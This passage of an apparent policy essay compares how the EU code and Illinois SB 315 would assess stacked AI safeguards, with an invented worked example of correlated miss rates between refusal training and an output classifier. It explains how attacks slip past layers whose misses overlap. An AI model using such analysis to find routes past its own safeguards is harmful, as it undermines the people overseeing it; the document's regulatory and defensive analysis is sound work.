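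Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees SB 315 as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. But this applies only to processes a company has promised, so a company that never promised to measure how its layers' misses overlap may not have to show anything about that overlap.

California and New York don't require recurring outside audits, but they require developers to report serious incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These reports could reveal a weakness that layers share, but only after an attack has got through.

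President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its own, including those on audits, if they impose equivalent or stricter requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

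### One stack under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer protects a model with refusal training, an output classifier and account bans. On its test prompts, refusal training misses 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 4% of harmful answers. The developer has decided that the risk is acceptable if no more than 1% of harmful requests get an answer. It multiplies the two rates and reports a joint miss rate of 0.2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

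An assessor who applied the EU code would first ask what the decision depends on. Without the classifier, the stack would miss 5% of requests, and without refusal training it would miss 4%. Either figure is well over the limit, so the decision depends on both layers. It also depends on how their misses overlap. If every case that the classifier misses also gets past refusal training, the joint miss rate is 4%. To stay within 1%, the correlation phi between the two layers' misses has to be below about 0.19:

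0.002 + phi × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≤ 0.01

Yang compared two language-model judges and found a phi coefficient of about 0.43 between them. That value would put this stack at roughly 2%. Under Appendix 3.3, the assessor would have good reason to ask for a measurement.

The measurement wouldn't take much work. If 5% of harmful requests get past refusal training, the classifier may miss at most a fifth of those if the whole stack is to let through no more than 1%. The developer could show this with 95% confidence if the classifier caught all of 14 randomly chosen answers that got past refusal training, or 21 of 22. It would take about 280 harmful prompts to get 14 such answers, or 440 to get 22. Because the code requires testing under adversarial pressure, the assessor could also ask for answers that red teamers obtained while trying to beat both layers.

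If the developer's limit were 5% instead of 1%, the classifier would meet it alone. The developer could then test refusal training lightly, without claiming that the two layers are independent, as long as its evidence about the classifier was strong. So the same clause can require very different amounts of testing for the same layer, depending on the risk the developer accepts.

Account bans don't affect the 1% figure, because they don't block any individual answer. If the developer also argued that bans keep attackers from collecting the many answers they need, its decision would also depend on the bans, so it would have to test them.

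The Illinois auditor would start from the developer's published framework. If the developer wrote there that it checks the classifier every quarter and keeps its miss rate below 5%, the auditor could ask for the quarterly results. If the developer wrote only that it uses "multiple layers of protection", the auditor could confirm that the layers exist and look for material gaps, but would have no target to compare them with.

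| What the assessor wants to know | EU code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers there are, and their limitations | The developer must describe all of them to the AI Office | The framework must address mitigations, in the developer's own terms |
| How the layers are wired | The developer must keep a detailed description and provide it on request | Depends on the framework |
| Whether the layers withstand attack | The developer must test this, as deeply as its decision requires | Depends on the framework |
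| Whether the layers miss the same cases | Not mentioned, but relevant if the decision depends on it | Depends on the framework, unless the auditor calls it a material gap |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |

The Illinois approach could discourage developers from being specific, because an auditor has more chances to find a violation when a developer sets a numerical target for each layer than when its framework is vague. Publishing the frameworks may offset this somewhat, since customers and journalists can see which ones are vague.

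### Fixed rules or developer discretion

One problem with a fixed rule for every layer is that it depends on how a layer is defined. If a regulator required each layer to catch 95% of harmful cases, a developer could combine two weak classifiers and call them one layer. The developer could also remove any layer that fell short, even if that made the stack worse. The crude list of patterns in Yang's study would fail almost any fixed standard, even though it caught a few harmful actions that three language-model judges all missed.

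A fixed rule could also direct testing to the wrong layer. In the BARBICAN gateway, for example, making the final classifier meet a strict target would have taken effort without improving security much. The developer can see this because it knows how its layers are connected, but a rule that applies to every company can't be fitted to each system's design.

NIST says that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. This is another reason for caution, because a rule written now could lock in tests that researchers will soon consider poor. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the controls required under the AI Act should depend on how severe and uncertain the risks are. On that reasoning, a stack that guards against biological weapons and one that guards against spam shouldn't have to meet the same target.

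One argument for fixed rules is that without them, the developer chooses the target, the test cases and how to count successes. These choices can affect the results more than the safeguards do. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio got very different results for GPT-6 Astra, mainly because their prompts and scoring differed. To get comparable results, a regulator would have to fix the target, the test cases and the grading, and keep the cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

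Discretion also requires regulators to have staff who understand classifiers, red teaming and statistics well enough to assess an individual argument about a stack. The drafters of the EU code recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff, and warned that talented technical staff are hard to recruit. A small office can check a numerical rule much more easily than a safety case. The older safety standards dealt with a similar difficulty by capping the credit that engineers may claim when they can't measure how protections depend on one another.

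A regulator could also specify the evidence developers must provide instead of the miss rate. Developers would choose their own layers and targets, but one layer could count toward another's requirement only if the developer had tested it on cases that the other layer missed. For the stack above, as few as 14 missed answers would be enough. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, finding enough missed answers would take nearly 30,000 prompts, as many as an end-to-end test, so the rule would save developers almost no testing.
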